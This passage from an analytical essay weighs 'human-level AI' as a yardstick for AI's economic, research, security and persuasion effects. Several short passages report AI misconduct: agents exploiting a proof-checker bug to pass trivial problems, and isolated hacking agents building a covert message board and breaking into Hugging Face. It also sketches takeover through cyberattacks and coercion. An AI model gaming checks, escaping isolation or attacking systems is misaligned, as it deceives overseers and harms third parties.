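Counting workers describes the group route to superintelligence better than it describes the other routes. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to a superintelligence, even if no single system were smarter than a person. But they don't know how much groups of AI systems would gain from working together. Human groups benefit from dividing the work and combining different skills. In today's AI groups, the "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions, and most of the gain comes from working in parallel.

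They also list seven obstacles, each with something that might offset it.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material for training | Simulations, trial-and-error learning, AI-generated data |
| Resources | Investment, chips or energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, more efficient hardware and software |
| Method | Today's kind of neural network can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with help from weaker AI |
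| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | More capable and cheaper AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Groups of systems, or learning directly from the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above human level | Tests written by AI, open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits on AI | Competition between companies and between countries |

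Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which of these will matter most. But the abstraction barrier is the most important for the human baseline, because it could keep individual systems near human level. If it did, estimates based on head counts would be much more accurate than the critics expect.

To illustrate the barrier, they imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could work out general relativity without the concepts of calculus or universal gravitation. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model would be worse than people, since no person of that period worked out general relativity either. It took many scientists more than two centuries, with experiments and astronomical observations that the imagined model doesn't get.

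Genewein and colleagues think that if progress continues past human level, society might go through a series of transformations instead of a single one when AGI arrives. An estimate of life "after AGI" would then describe only one stage of that series.

### Abilities without a human counterpart

Counting workers is especially awkward when an AI system does something people can't do, or does it in a way they can't. Predicting protein structures is an example. Suppose, for illustration, that a scientist takes a year to work out one structure by experiment, and a program predicts a million in the same time. The program equals a million scientists by output, but none if the count includes only those who could do the work the same way, because no scientist can predict the structures just by thinking.

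Neither number is a good measure of the program's effect. Nobody would have paid a million scientists to do this work, so valuing the predictions at a million salaries probably overstates their worth by a lot. However, being able to look up almost any structure immediately could change how biologists choose their experiments, in a way that getting the same structures slowly would not. An analyst would do better to ask what biologists can do now that they couldn't before.

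Copies of an AI model can also pool what they learn in a way that humans cannot. A model learns through small adjustments to the numbers inside it. If many copies of the same model work on different cases, a developer can average the adjustments from each case and apply the result to every copy. A thousand copies of an AI doctor, each seeing 20 patients a day, would together see 20,000 a day. A human doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 220 days a year would see 132,000 in a thirty-year career, a number the copies would pass within a week.

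This example assumes that a copy learns as much from another copy's patient as from its own. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn to make good ones. Most current models also stop learning once training ends, so their developers can pool experience during training but usually not while the models are in use. AI doctors would need some form of continual learning to pool their experience in a hospital.

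Exact duplication is less speculative, because developers already do it. The speed with which a workforce can grow may matter as much as the number of copies, which is the benefit people usually think of. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training a human researcher takes years. A company with a capable AI researcher could probably run 20 times as many copies within hours, by taking computers off other work, or within weeks, by installing new ones. It could have them design chips this month and study a new virus the next. An analyst who assigns a fixed number of AI workers to each field would miss how quickly they can be added and reassigned.

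Some differences in kind may favour people. Genewein and colleagues discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people develop rich internal models of the world and of each other because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data might never need them. Training on human writing seems to have given AI systems some grasp of human concepts, but it's unclear whether that is enough.

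### The value of work that people cannot do

Economists have also criticized the human baseline as too low. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that machines that imitate people can be harder to build and less valuable than machines that do what people can't. Evolution has made people good at comforting babies and picking ripe blueberries, which are hard for machines, but machines can scan billions of web pages and etch millions of transistors onto a piece of silicon, which no person could do.

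In his main thought experiment, Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of his fellow Greeks. The machines herded the sheep, made the pots, wove the tunics, repaired the carts, and burned incense and chanted for the sick. The Greeks would have had a life of leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below today's. Brynjolfsson concludes that most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services rather than cheaper versions of old ones. He cites research showing that 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

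This is a strong objection to any estimate that adds up the wages of the jobs AI could take over. Such an estimate made in ancient Greece would have included a high value for free pottery and nothing for antibiotics. The objection is weaker against the estimates of Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours, because human-level AI, in the sense that matters for the lower bound, can do research and so can create new goods. Daedalus's machines do only what the Greeks were already doing, and the story leaves out inventors, including Daedalus himself. If he had automated his own job too, the machines could have kept inventing and might eventually have discovered antibiotics.

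Brynjolfsson also worries about power. Employers still need workers whom machines make more productive, so those workers can demand a share of the gains, but workers whom machines replace lose that bargaining power and come to depend on whoever owns the machines. This is the "trap" of his title. The human baseline represents this danger quite accurately, because a worker whom a machine can replace loses bargaining power whether or not the machine is superhuman. An analyst who relies on the baseline may therefore get the harm to workers about right but greatly underestimate what the machines could add.

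### When a low estimate becomes misleading

Defenders of the baseline can accept nearly all of this because they intend it as a minimum, which can be correct even if it is far below the true figure. 80,000 Hours says that the effects could be even more dramatic if AI exceeds human abilities, which it thinks probable. A minimum may be enough for someone deciding whether advanced AI deserves attention at all.

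The defence of human level as a minimum fails if people start treating it as a best guess. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. A footnote adds that "a century in a decade may well be an understatement", but readers are much more likely to remember the estimate than the footnote.

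Underestimating how much AI could speed up events could matter a lot for planning. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts only 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course. They would barely have had that long at ten times the speed, and at twenty times the whole crisis would have lasted under 16 hours. An estimate that is too low by a factor of two could lead a government to design emergency procedures that are too slow to use.

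MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that real crises wouldn't speed up this neatly, because technology can accelerate while people and institutions don't. In another comparison, they imagine the technology of the last hundred years arriving on its actual schedule, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Treating human level as a minimum is also little help with risks that extra people wouldn't create. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of challenges includes the risk that whoever controls superintelligent AI might use it to seize power. If someone tried this with human soldiers and officials, some of them might refuse. Copies of one system might all share the same goals, as *Superintelligence 5* notes, and if those goals included obeying their owner, none of them would refuse. An analyst who pictured a million copies as a million new citizens, each with their own loyalties,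 could get the number right and still miss this danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask what rights digital beings should have. Counting AI systems as workers doesn't answer that question and makes it easy to overlook.

Checking the work also gets harder above human level. An employer who hires a thousand accountants can hire another to audit them, but nobody can audit work that no person understands. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers had AI agents prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents. Some agents then pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

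Both the cheating and the whistleblowing look very human, so someone who pictured the agents as people would have had a fairly good idea of what to expect. If the proofs had been too long or too strange for any mathematician to follow, that person would have been less prepared, and the organisers would have had to rely on the faulty checker or on the agents who chose to speak up.

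## The case that large effects can come before human level

Critics of the threshold claim argue that AI could have large effects before it reaches human level, because a system needs only the abilities that a particular effect requires, and hardly any effect requires every ability people have. A system that could shut down a country's power grid would be a serious danger even if it couldn't teach a child to read.

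### Three sizes of effect

The terms "human-level AI" and "AGI" suggest a focus on machines that resemble humans or can do almost anything. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer "transformative AI" because many other kinds of system could have very large effects. Karnofsky had defined the term in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that this definition and three others were too vague, because nobody had specified what a comparable change would look like.

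Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone base their own definition on "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even if it had the will, knowledge and resources to try. Getting rid of electricity now would probably kill a huge number of people, because hospitals and trade depend on it. Nuclear weapons permanently changed how great powers deal with each other. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone then sort changes into three levels by how extreme the changes are and how many parts of life they affect.

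| Level | What changes for good | Historical comparison | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One field, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Most important parts of life, probably with a widespread rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Software that people operate by talking to it, automated decision-making |
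| Radically transformative | The course of human progress and well-being as a whole | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

An analyst can use these levels to test the threshold claim separately for each size of effect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI might reach the lowest level without further technical progress, if governments and armies used existing systems more widely. Their argument is less clear at the top level. They say that radical change might not need "fully human-level intelligence", but the systems they have in mind could replace workers in most current jobs, which is already close to human-level AI by some of the looser definitions. The threshold claim could therefore be false for a change like the one nuclear weapons caused but roughly true for another industrial revolution.

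The lowest level is also easier to reach than its name suggests. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, first patented in 1878, as a design the world is now stuck with. It could count as narrowly transformative under the wording of their definition because it is a practically irreversible change in one domain. A claim that AI has reached this level should therefore include how much has changed.

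Smaller changes may or may not lead to larger ones. Steam power drove the industrial revolution, but nuclear weapons didn't directly lead to any broader transformation. A radical change might also come without smaller ones before it, in which case a government that waited for warning signs would act too late.

### A separate threshold for each effect

An analyst could pick an effect and ask what AI would need to be able to do to cause it, instead of asking when AI will reach human level. The answers look quite different for research, the economy, an AI takeover and the moral status of AI.

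A good researcher has a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. An AI system without that sense might make up for it by pursuing every plausible question at once, if experiments were cheap enough. It could then speed up research a great deal while still being worse than people at an important part of the job. Reaching human level also might not be enough to have a large effect. A single system that was as good as a human researcher, but no cheaper or faster, would add as much as hiring one more person.

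AI could change the economy dramatically while still lacking many human skills. Suppose it could do 80% of jobs and none of the other 20%. By a strict definition it would be far below human level, but most workers would have to find something else to do. The same goes for a system that could do all office work but no physical work.

A system that tried to take power from people would need only the skills that matter in that struggle. It wouldn't have to be a great composer or art historian, as the short post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* points out. If it could carry out cyberattacks by itself, it might be able to coerce people with threats. A lack of memory between sessions may be what stops a system from pursuing a long-term plan, and developers could add memory without making the system more intelligent.

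Human-level performance is least useful as a baseline for deciding whether an AI system deserves moral consideration, because matching people at cognitive tasks seems neither necessary for moral status nor enough to establish it. Most people think it matters how they treat a dog, though a dog can do almost none of the tasks on any list of human cognitive abilities. A system trained on human writing might also describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any.

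An AI's inability to do something is therefore reassuring only if the effect in question depends on that ability. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* gives the example of someone who dismisses an AI that can explain jokes because it can't invent a new salsa recipe. In the comments, one reader defends the term as a convenient name for hypothetical systems that are neither obviously better nor obviously worse than people overall. That seems fair for thought experiments like Karnofsky's, but it doesn't support the threshold claim, which is about when real effects will arrive.

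### Succeeding without a human skill

Setting a separate threshold for each effect requires knowing which skills that effect depends on, and people are not very good at guessing this. When a computer first beat the best chess players, those players probably still had better intuition for the game. The program won because it could search through vastly more sequences of moves. Some Go programs that could beat the best professionals had a weakness in judging whether a group of stones was being surrounded, and amateurs later learned to beat them by exploiting it. Before then, most Go players would probably have said that nobody could beat a champion without that skill.

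So a machine can match a person's result with a different mix of skills, using great strength in one to make up for weakness in another. It is less clear how far this extends beyond board games. A chess program is given all the rules and can test a move without playing it, whereas a company choosing a new chief executive can't try out a million candidates and take back the bad ones. This kind of substitution probably works best where a system can easily make many attempts or where quantity matters, and worst where each attempt takes weeks. The Go amateurs also showed that a missing skill can matter again when an opponent looks for it.

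*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a future in which broad capability comes from many specialised AI services instead of one human-like agent. For example, one service might translate contracts, another might design circuits, and a third might check the designs for faults. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone draw on his work when they suggest that AI systems could together replace most jobs after repeated improvements in which people still take part.

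No single service in Drexler's scenario would be at human level, so the scenario is a counterexample to the threshold claim if that claim means that large effects require one machine that can do everything. But a set of services that could together do every cognitive task as well as a person would amount to human-level AI, and someone could keep the threshold claim by counting the whole set. They would then have to track all the services, because a person waiting for a company to announce its first AGI might never notice that the set had reached that level.

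### Tests of cyberattacks

Computer security provides some of the best evidence on what AI can do before it matches people at everything. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the Institute estimates would take human experts 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

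In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. No one defended either simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

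The Institute then built a harder test, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so luck is not a plausible explanation this time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run by the newer model took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At the hourly cost Epoch AI assumes for a software engineer, $168 would buy about two to three hours of work.

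The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the Institute as saying that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable claim about the models, which might do better with more money or better tools, but it is more doubtful when applied to real companies. The Institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error let the models start further inside it than intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

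These tests also measure what the models can do, not how they have affected society. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but "AI-assisted" could mean anything from drafting a fake email to running the whole attack.

### Tests of persuasion

AI also seems to have overtaken skilled people at persuasion, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations in total. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, then rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, ordinary members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3,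 and AI by about 13.

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them came back after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them study the AI that had beaten them, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it down to human typing speed and cut its messages from almost 300 words to about 55. These limits reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made in each conversation from around 37 to around 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted changes of opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. So the AI seems to have won by saying more, much as the chess program won by searching more, and probably not by understanding people better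 than a champion debater does.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat. AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Canvassers usually talk to people instead of typing, so the format may have put them at a disadvantage.

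Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations. This makes it harder to argue that AI persuasion would permanently change people's beliefs. But a campaign only needs people to stay persuaded until they vote, and an election result can be very hard to undo.

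### A test of laboratory work

Not every impressive ability has had a large effect. By 2025, language models were outscoring experts on written biology tests, and many people worried that the models would let beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time with safety filters off.

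Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. There were signs of a modest benefit, since a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 tracked stages. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It also used models more than a year older than the ones that solved the Institute's hardest test.

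Still, this is roughly the result we would expect given the limits of substitution. A model attacking a computer network can try something, see it fail and try again within seconds, but a beginner growing cells has to wait days to find out what went wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show things that text can't, such as how to hold an instrument. Besides lacking hands-on skill, participants often got wrong technical details from the models, so in this case the models' high test scores also exaggerated how useful their knowledge was.

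### Narrow skills or early general ability

A defender of the threshold claim can point out that none of the AI models in these studies is a narrow tool. Help Net Security describes both Astra models as general-purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 came second in the April security test and also raised more money than the canvassers, two tasks with little in common. Perhaps these models can do such things because they are getting closer to human ability in general. The results would then be early effects of approaching human level, and weak evidence of what a system with only one or two strong skills could do.

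The speed of progress weakly supports this explanation. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of security tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using data from METR, it put the figure for software tasks at 4.2 months. One would expect similar rates if both kinds of task relied on a single general ability. But breaking into computers and writing software require many of the same skills, so the rates might be similar anyway.

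80,000 Hours rejects the threshold claim and thinks disruption could build up as AI automates one task after another. But its main argument is about broadly skilled systems, because it thinks they have the highest and most obvious chance of transforming society.

Even if the defender is right, the threshold claim is false as stated, because the effects would begin while AI is still approaching human level. But the disagreement matters for planning. If general ability drives the effects, planners can use a forecast date for human-level AI as a guide and expect the effects to begin somewhat earlier. If particular skills drive them, the date is of little use, and governments would do better to track each skill separately.

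The clearest evidence that large effects come from particular skills would be a system that had a large effect despite being excellent at one thing and poor at almost everything else. AlphaFold comes close, since it changed how biologists study proteins but can do little else. For cyberattacks, the equivalent would be a model trained only for security work that matched the Astra models. If several developers seriously tried to build such a model and general models kept outperforming their attempts, that would be evidence that the effects come from general ability.

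Hackenburg and colleagues have, in effect, run part of such a test on persuasion. When they slowed the AI down, its lead disappeared although its general ability hadn't changed, so the lead seems to have depended on speed and volume. But even the slowed AI tied with coached debaters, which must take a good deal of general ability, and 300 words of incoherent text would probably persuade nobody. A useful next step would be to test how many people a much weaker model persuades when it writes as much text as quickly.

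Another way to find out would be to repeat the laboratory trial with the Astra models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Institute's hardest test, while the Astra models got near-perfect results. If general ability explains that improvement, the Astra models should also help beginners in a laboratory much more than the 2025 models did. If beginners still did no better with AI than without it, security and laboratory work would appear to have separate thresholds. A large improvement would be harder to interpret, because the developer might also have trained the newer models specifically on biology.

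## The case that effects depend on more than capability

In the laboratory trial, models that outscored experts on written tests made no clear difference to how well beginners did the lab work. Some critics of the baseline expect something similar in the wider economy. They think AI could match people at every cognitive task and still change little for decades, so they reject the lower-bound claim.

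### From invention to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, among the best-known defenders of this view, argue that an invention affects the economy only after several further steps, which happen at the speed of people and institutions. Suppose a developer invents a model that can assess insurance claims as well as any claims handler. Somebody then has to build a product that can read an insurer's old records and cope with missing documents. Insurers have to buy the product, train their staff and satisfy regulators. Finally, they have to reorganise, because if every claim still waits for a weekly committee, customers may notice no improvement even though the assessment now takes a minute.

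Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They point out that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable because it continued for decades.

This argument concerns the speed of AI's effects more than their size. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years and is 19 times as large after a century. Someone could accept the argument and still believe that human-level AI will eventually change as much as industrialisation did. The argument weakens the lower-bound claim only when that claim includes a timescale, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim about a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

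Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AGI is a clear milestone. In 2025, they imagined a much better version of o3, then OpenAI's newest model, that would always find the right web page and could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. It would meet some definitions of AGI, but it would probably fail at plenty of real work because it couldn't pick up a new skill on the job without further training. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was impossible to miss and had immediate consequences. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

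"AI as Normal Technology" uses similar reasoning against the fear that AI will take control. It distinguishes a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what it is in a position to change. Power depends on the accounts, money and machines the system can reach. A model capable of running a power station has no power over one unless someone connects it. On this view, Karnofsky was too quick to infer the power of 300 million AI copies from their capability.

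The distinction is useful, but a capable system can gain access that nobody meant to give it. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes an example from July 2026. During a test of their hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents got in because they were good at hacking, so in computer security, capability can be a way to gain power.

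Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to put most people out of work suddenly, either. As machines make some tasks cheap, people move to tasks that machines don't yet do. In an interview with Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, gave the example of David Ricardo, an economist who came to fear in the early 19th century that machinery would leave everyone unemployed. Ricardo was right that machines would take over the jobs he knew. But goods became cheaper, people spent the savings on services, and by Imas's account the share of prime-age adults in work is now the highest on record apart from the peak in 2000. Imas told the story to show how hard prediction is, and he doesn't claim the same thing will happen again.

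Moving to other tasks might not protect people from AI that did every cognitive task, because they would be in the same position as the bank tellers, with much less other work to move into. They could still do physical work or jobs where customers want a human, such as a ballerina or a barista. Imas calls these jobs the "relational sector". Moving to other tasks therefore protects people much better against AI that falls short of human level than against AI that reaches it.

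The diffusion argument is most convincing for hospitals, schools and insurers, which have many people to persuade and many rules to follow, and least convincing where the user doesn't need anyone's cooperation. A criminal can use AI to break into a company's network before the company has retrained its staff, and an AI developer can use a new model in its own research before selling it to anyone. AI that matched people at every cognitive task could also do much of the slow work of adoption, including writing the product, teaching the staff to use it and preparing the regulator's paperwork. The staff and the regulator would still have to trust it, which might take years.

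### The September announcements

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers or safety, whichever definition the company used. OpenAI provided a test of this view on 3 September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra and its president welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

The economy has behaved roughly as they predicted. On 5 November, Imas wrote that it seemed "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential increases in what AI agents can do. At the end of October, Imas and colleagues had seen no big effects on employment or market structure, only leaner start-ups, flatter hierarchies, and steady or rising demand for experienced managers.

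The lack of major effects that autumn is weak evidence, though, because almost everybody would have predicted it. Even someone who thinks AGI will transform the world within five years wouldn't expect much in the first two months. It counts only against people who expected AGI to have immediate effects, as the atomic bomb did.

It is also weak evidence about human-level AI unless Astra is human-level, which researchers dispute. Goertzel told Musser that the model still lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would reason better than people after reading far less than they do, whereas current models have to read the entire internet.

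A dramatic change would also have been hard to interpret. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Microsoft offered voluntary departures to 60,000 employees, a quarter of its staff. On 18 November, eleven weeks after the Astra launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted those who stayed to direct AI agents. He was responding to what agents can do, and there is no sign that OpenAI's choice of words mattered. Narayanan and Kapoor could describe this as the normal reorganisation step, but their critics could ask why a step that should take decades has already started at one of the world's largest companies.

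For a more informative test, researchers could pick a specific task, such as assessing insurance claims, record when a model first did it as well as the staff, and measure how long insurers then took to hand it over to AI. If the handover typically took a year or two, the comparison with electricity would look wrong. An announcement of AGI can't settle the matter, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that people will be able to identify AGI only in hindsight, once they have seen its effects.

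### How the remaining tasks limit output

Even if every company adopted AI overnight, output might not rise much, because some essential tasks might take as long as before. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled this problem. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) summarises the model's main lesson, which is that machines could take over nearly all tasks while growth remained limited by the few that are essential and hard to improve. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that a string quartet needs as many players as it ever did. As other things get cheaper, the tasks that haven't improved take up a larger share of spending.

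The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. A car factory can't make up for missing tyres with extra windscreens, so the elasticity between them is close to zero. A cook can replace rice with potatoes fairly easily, so the elasticity between those two is high.

Suppose AI provides 100 times as much input to tasks that make up 80% of the economy by weight, and the other 20% get the same input as before. Output is then multiplied by

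(0.8 × 100^*ρ* + 0.2 × 1^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity.

If tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5, then *ρ* is −1 and output rises to 1 ÷ (0.008 + 0.2), or about 4.8 times its old level. Unlimited input to the automated tasks would remove the 0.008 and leave 1 ÷ 0.2, so output could never exceed five times its old level. Output rises to about 40 times its old level (100^0.8) at an elasticity of 1, and about 67 times (8.2²) at an elasticity of 2.

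| Input to the automated 80% | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 6.3 times | 7.5 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 40 times | 67 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.98 times | 251 times | 650 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, 1,000 times the input produces little more output than 100 times the input. This matters for estimates based on head counts, because they measure the input. An analyst could be wrong by a factor of ten about the number of copies and still get output almost exactly right. Even with a perfect count, the output estimate could be off by a factor of ten or more.

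Nobody knows the right elasticity for tasks that AI might do. Imas and colleagues use 0.5 in an example, drawing on earlier research about weak links in production. Erdil and Besiroglu cite research that puts the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States at 0.45 to 0.87. With 100 times the input, output would rise 3.7-fold at the bottom of that range and 30-fold at the top. The range may not apply to tasks, because replacing workers with machines isn't the same as replacing one task with another.

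The definition of human-level AI covers only cognitive tasks, so 20% of the work could easily remain slow. An architect's drawings could be free and arrive within minutes, but a house would still need bricklayers, electricians and a crane. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, told Patel that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated, because people still do some of the work further down the supply chain.

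Cheap cognitive work would also speed up robotics, but the physical work involved would limit how much. Millions of AI engineers could design better robot hands, write the software that controls them and test it in simulation. In the example, if robots took over half of the remaining 20%, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would double from five to ten. But engineers also have to test robots on real objects, and factories have to build them. Physical work would therefore remain a bottleneck, at least until robots could do most of the work of building more robots.

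### Whether growth could still explode

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed arguments for and against "explosive growth", which they define as world output rising by more than 30% a year. They conclude that bottlenecks may limit output much less than the worked example suggests, because the example assumes that everyone stays in their old job. If AI did 80% of the tasks, the people who had done them could move to the other 20%, which would then have five times as many workers. At an elasticity of 0.5, this raises the maximum output from 5 times the old level to 25 times. If AI did 90% of the tasks, the maximum would be 100 times the old level.

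Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same movement between tasks to protect people's jobs, but here it also speeds up growth. The size of this effect depends on how easily people can move. An accountant may need years to become an electrician, and retraining people does not increase the supply of farmland or copper.

Timing matters just as much, because a 25-fold increase spread evenly over 12 years is growth of about 31% a year, but over 50 years it is less than 7%. Slow diffusion could therefore prevent explosive growth even if bottlenecks didn't. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that long delays are possible and consider this one of their weaker arguments.

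They rely more on an argument from growth theory, which resembles Christiano's point about machines that build more machines. AI workers produce output that can buy more AI workers, and they also have ideas that everyone can use at once. In the model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, growth keeps accelerating if

*λ*/*φ* + *β* > 1.

Here *β* measures how strongly output responds to extra machines and AI workers, and would be 1 if doubling them doubled output. The ratio *λ*/*φ* measures how strongly productivity responds to extra research, allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for this ratio from US economic data, so *β* only has to exceed 0.68.

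Another of their arguments doesn't require any new ideas, only cheap AI workers. They calculate that growth would exceed 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker were no more than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output that society saves and invests. If an AI worker needs as much computing as their central estimate for a human brain, it costs about $15,000, and saving 20% of output is enough. Western countries have often saved that much. If the brain needs ten times as much computing, society would have to invest everything it produced, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth would then look unlikely at current prices.

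Their calculation leaves out robots. They mention that an advanced industrial robot, such as one used for spot welding, costs around $100,000. Adding one robot to each $15,000 worker would raise the required saving rate to more than 80%. Robots should get cheaper as people use more of them, and one that worked day and night could do several people's jobs. Still, the physical part of the work affects the result far more than the thinking does.

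Erdil and Besiroglu also consider whether governments would stop explosive growth, for example by restricting large training runs or requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. They think this is unlikely because the rewards for allowing AI would be so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but smugglers still got workers, machines and blueprints out. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals, but weaker evidence that domestic rules would fail, because smuggling wouldn't help a hospital avoid a law requiring a doctor to sign every prescription.

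They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warn against high confidence because the models are being applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. However, they assume AI that can replace human labour broadly. Someone who assumes AI can do only cognitive work should consider explosive growth less likely, unless they also expect robots to follow soon afterwards.

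### Why a single agent may be the wrong unit

Imas and colleagues give a reason, separate from slow adoption and physical work, to doubt the baseline. Tests usually compare one AI agent with one person, but in an economy organisations compete with each other. The companion essay *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that coordination thresholds, and not just AI's skills, trigger economic transformation.

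Their model separates two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, and it raises each worker's output in a firm of any size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how large a firm can grow before the burden of adding another worker outweighs the benefit.

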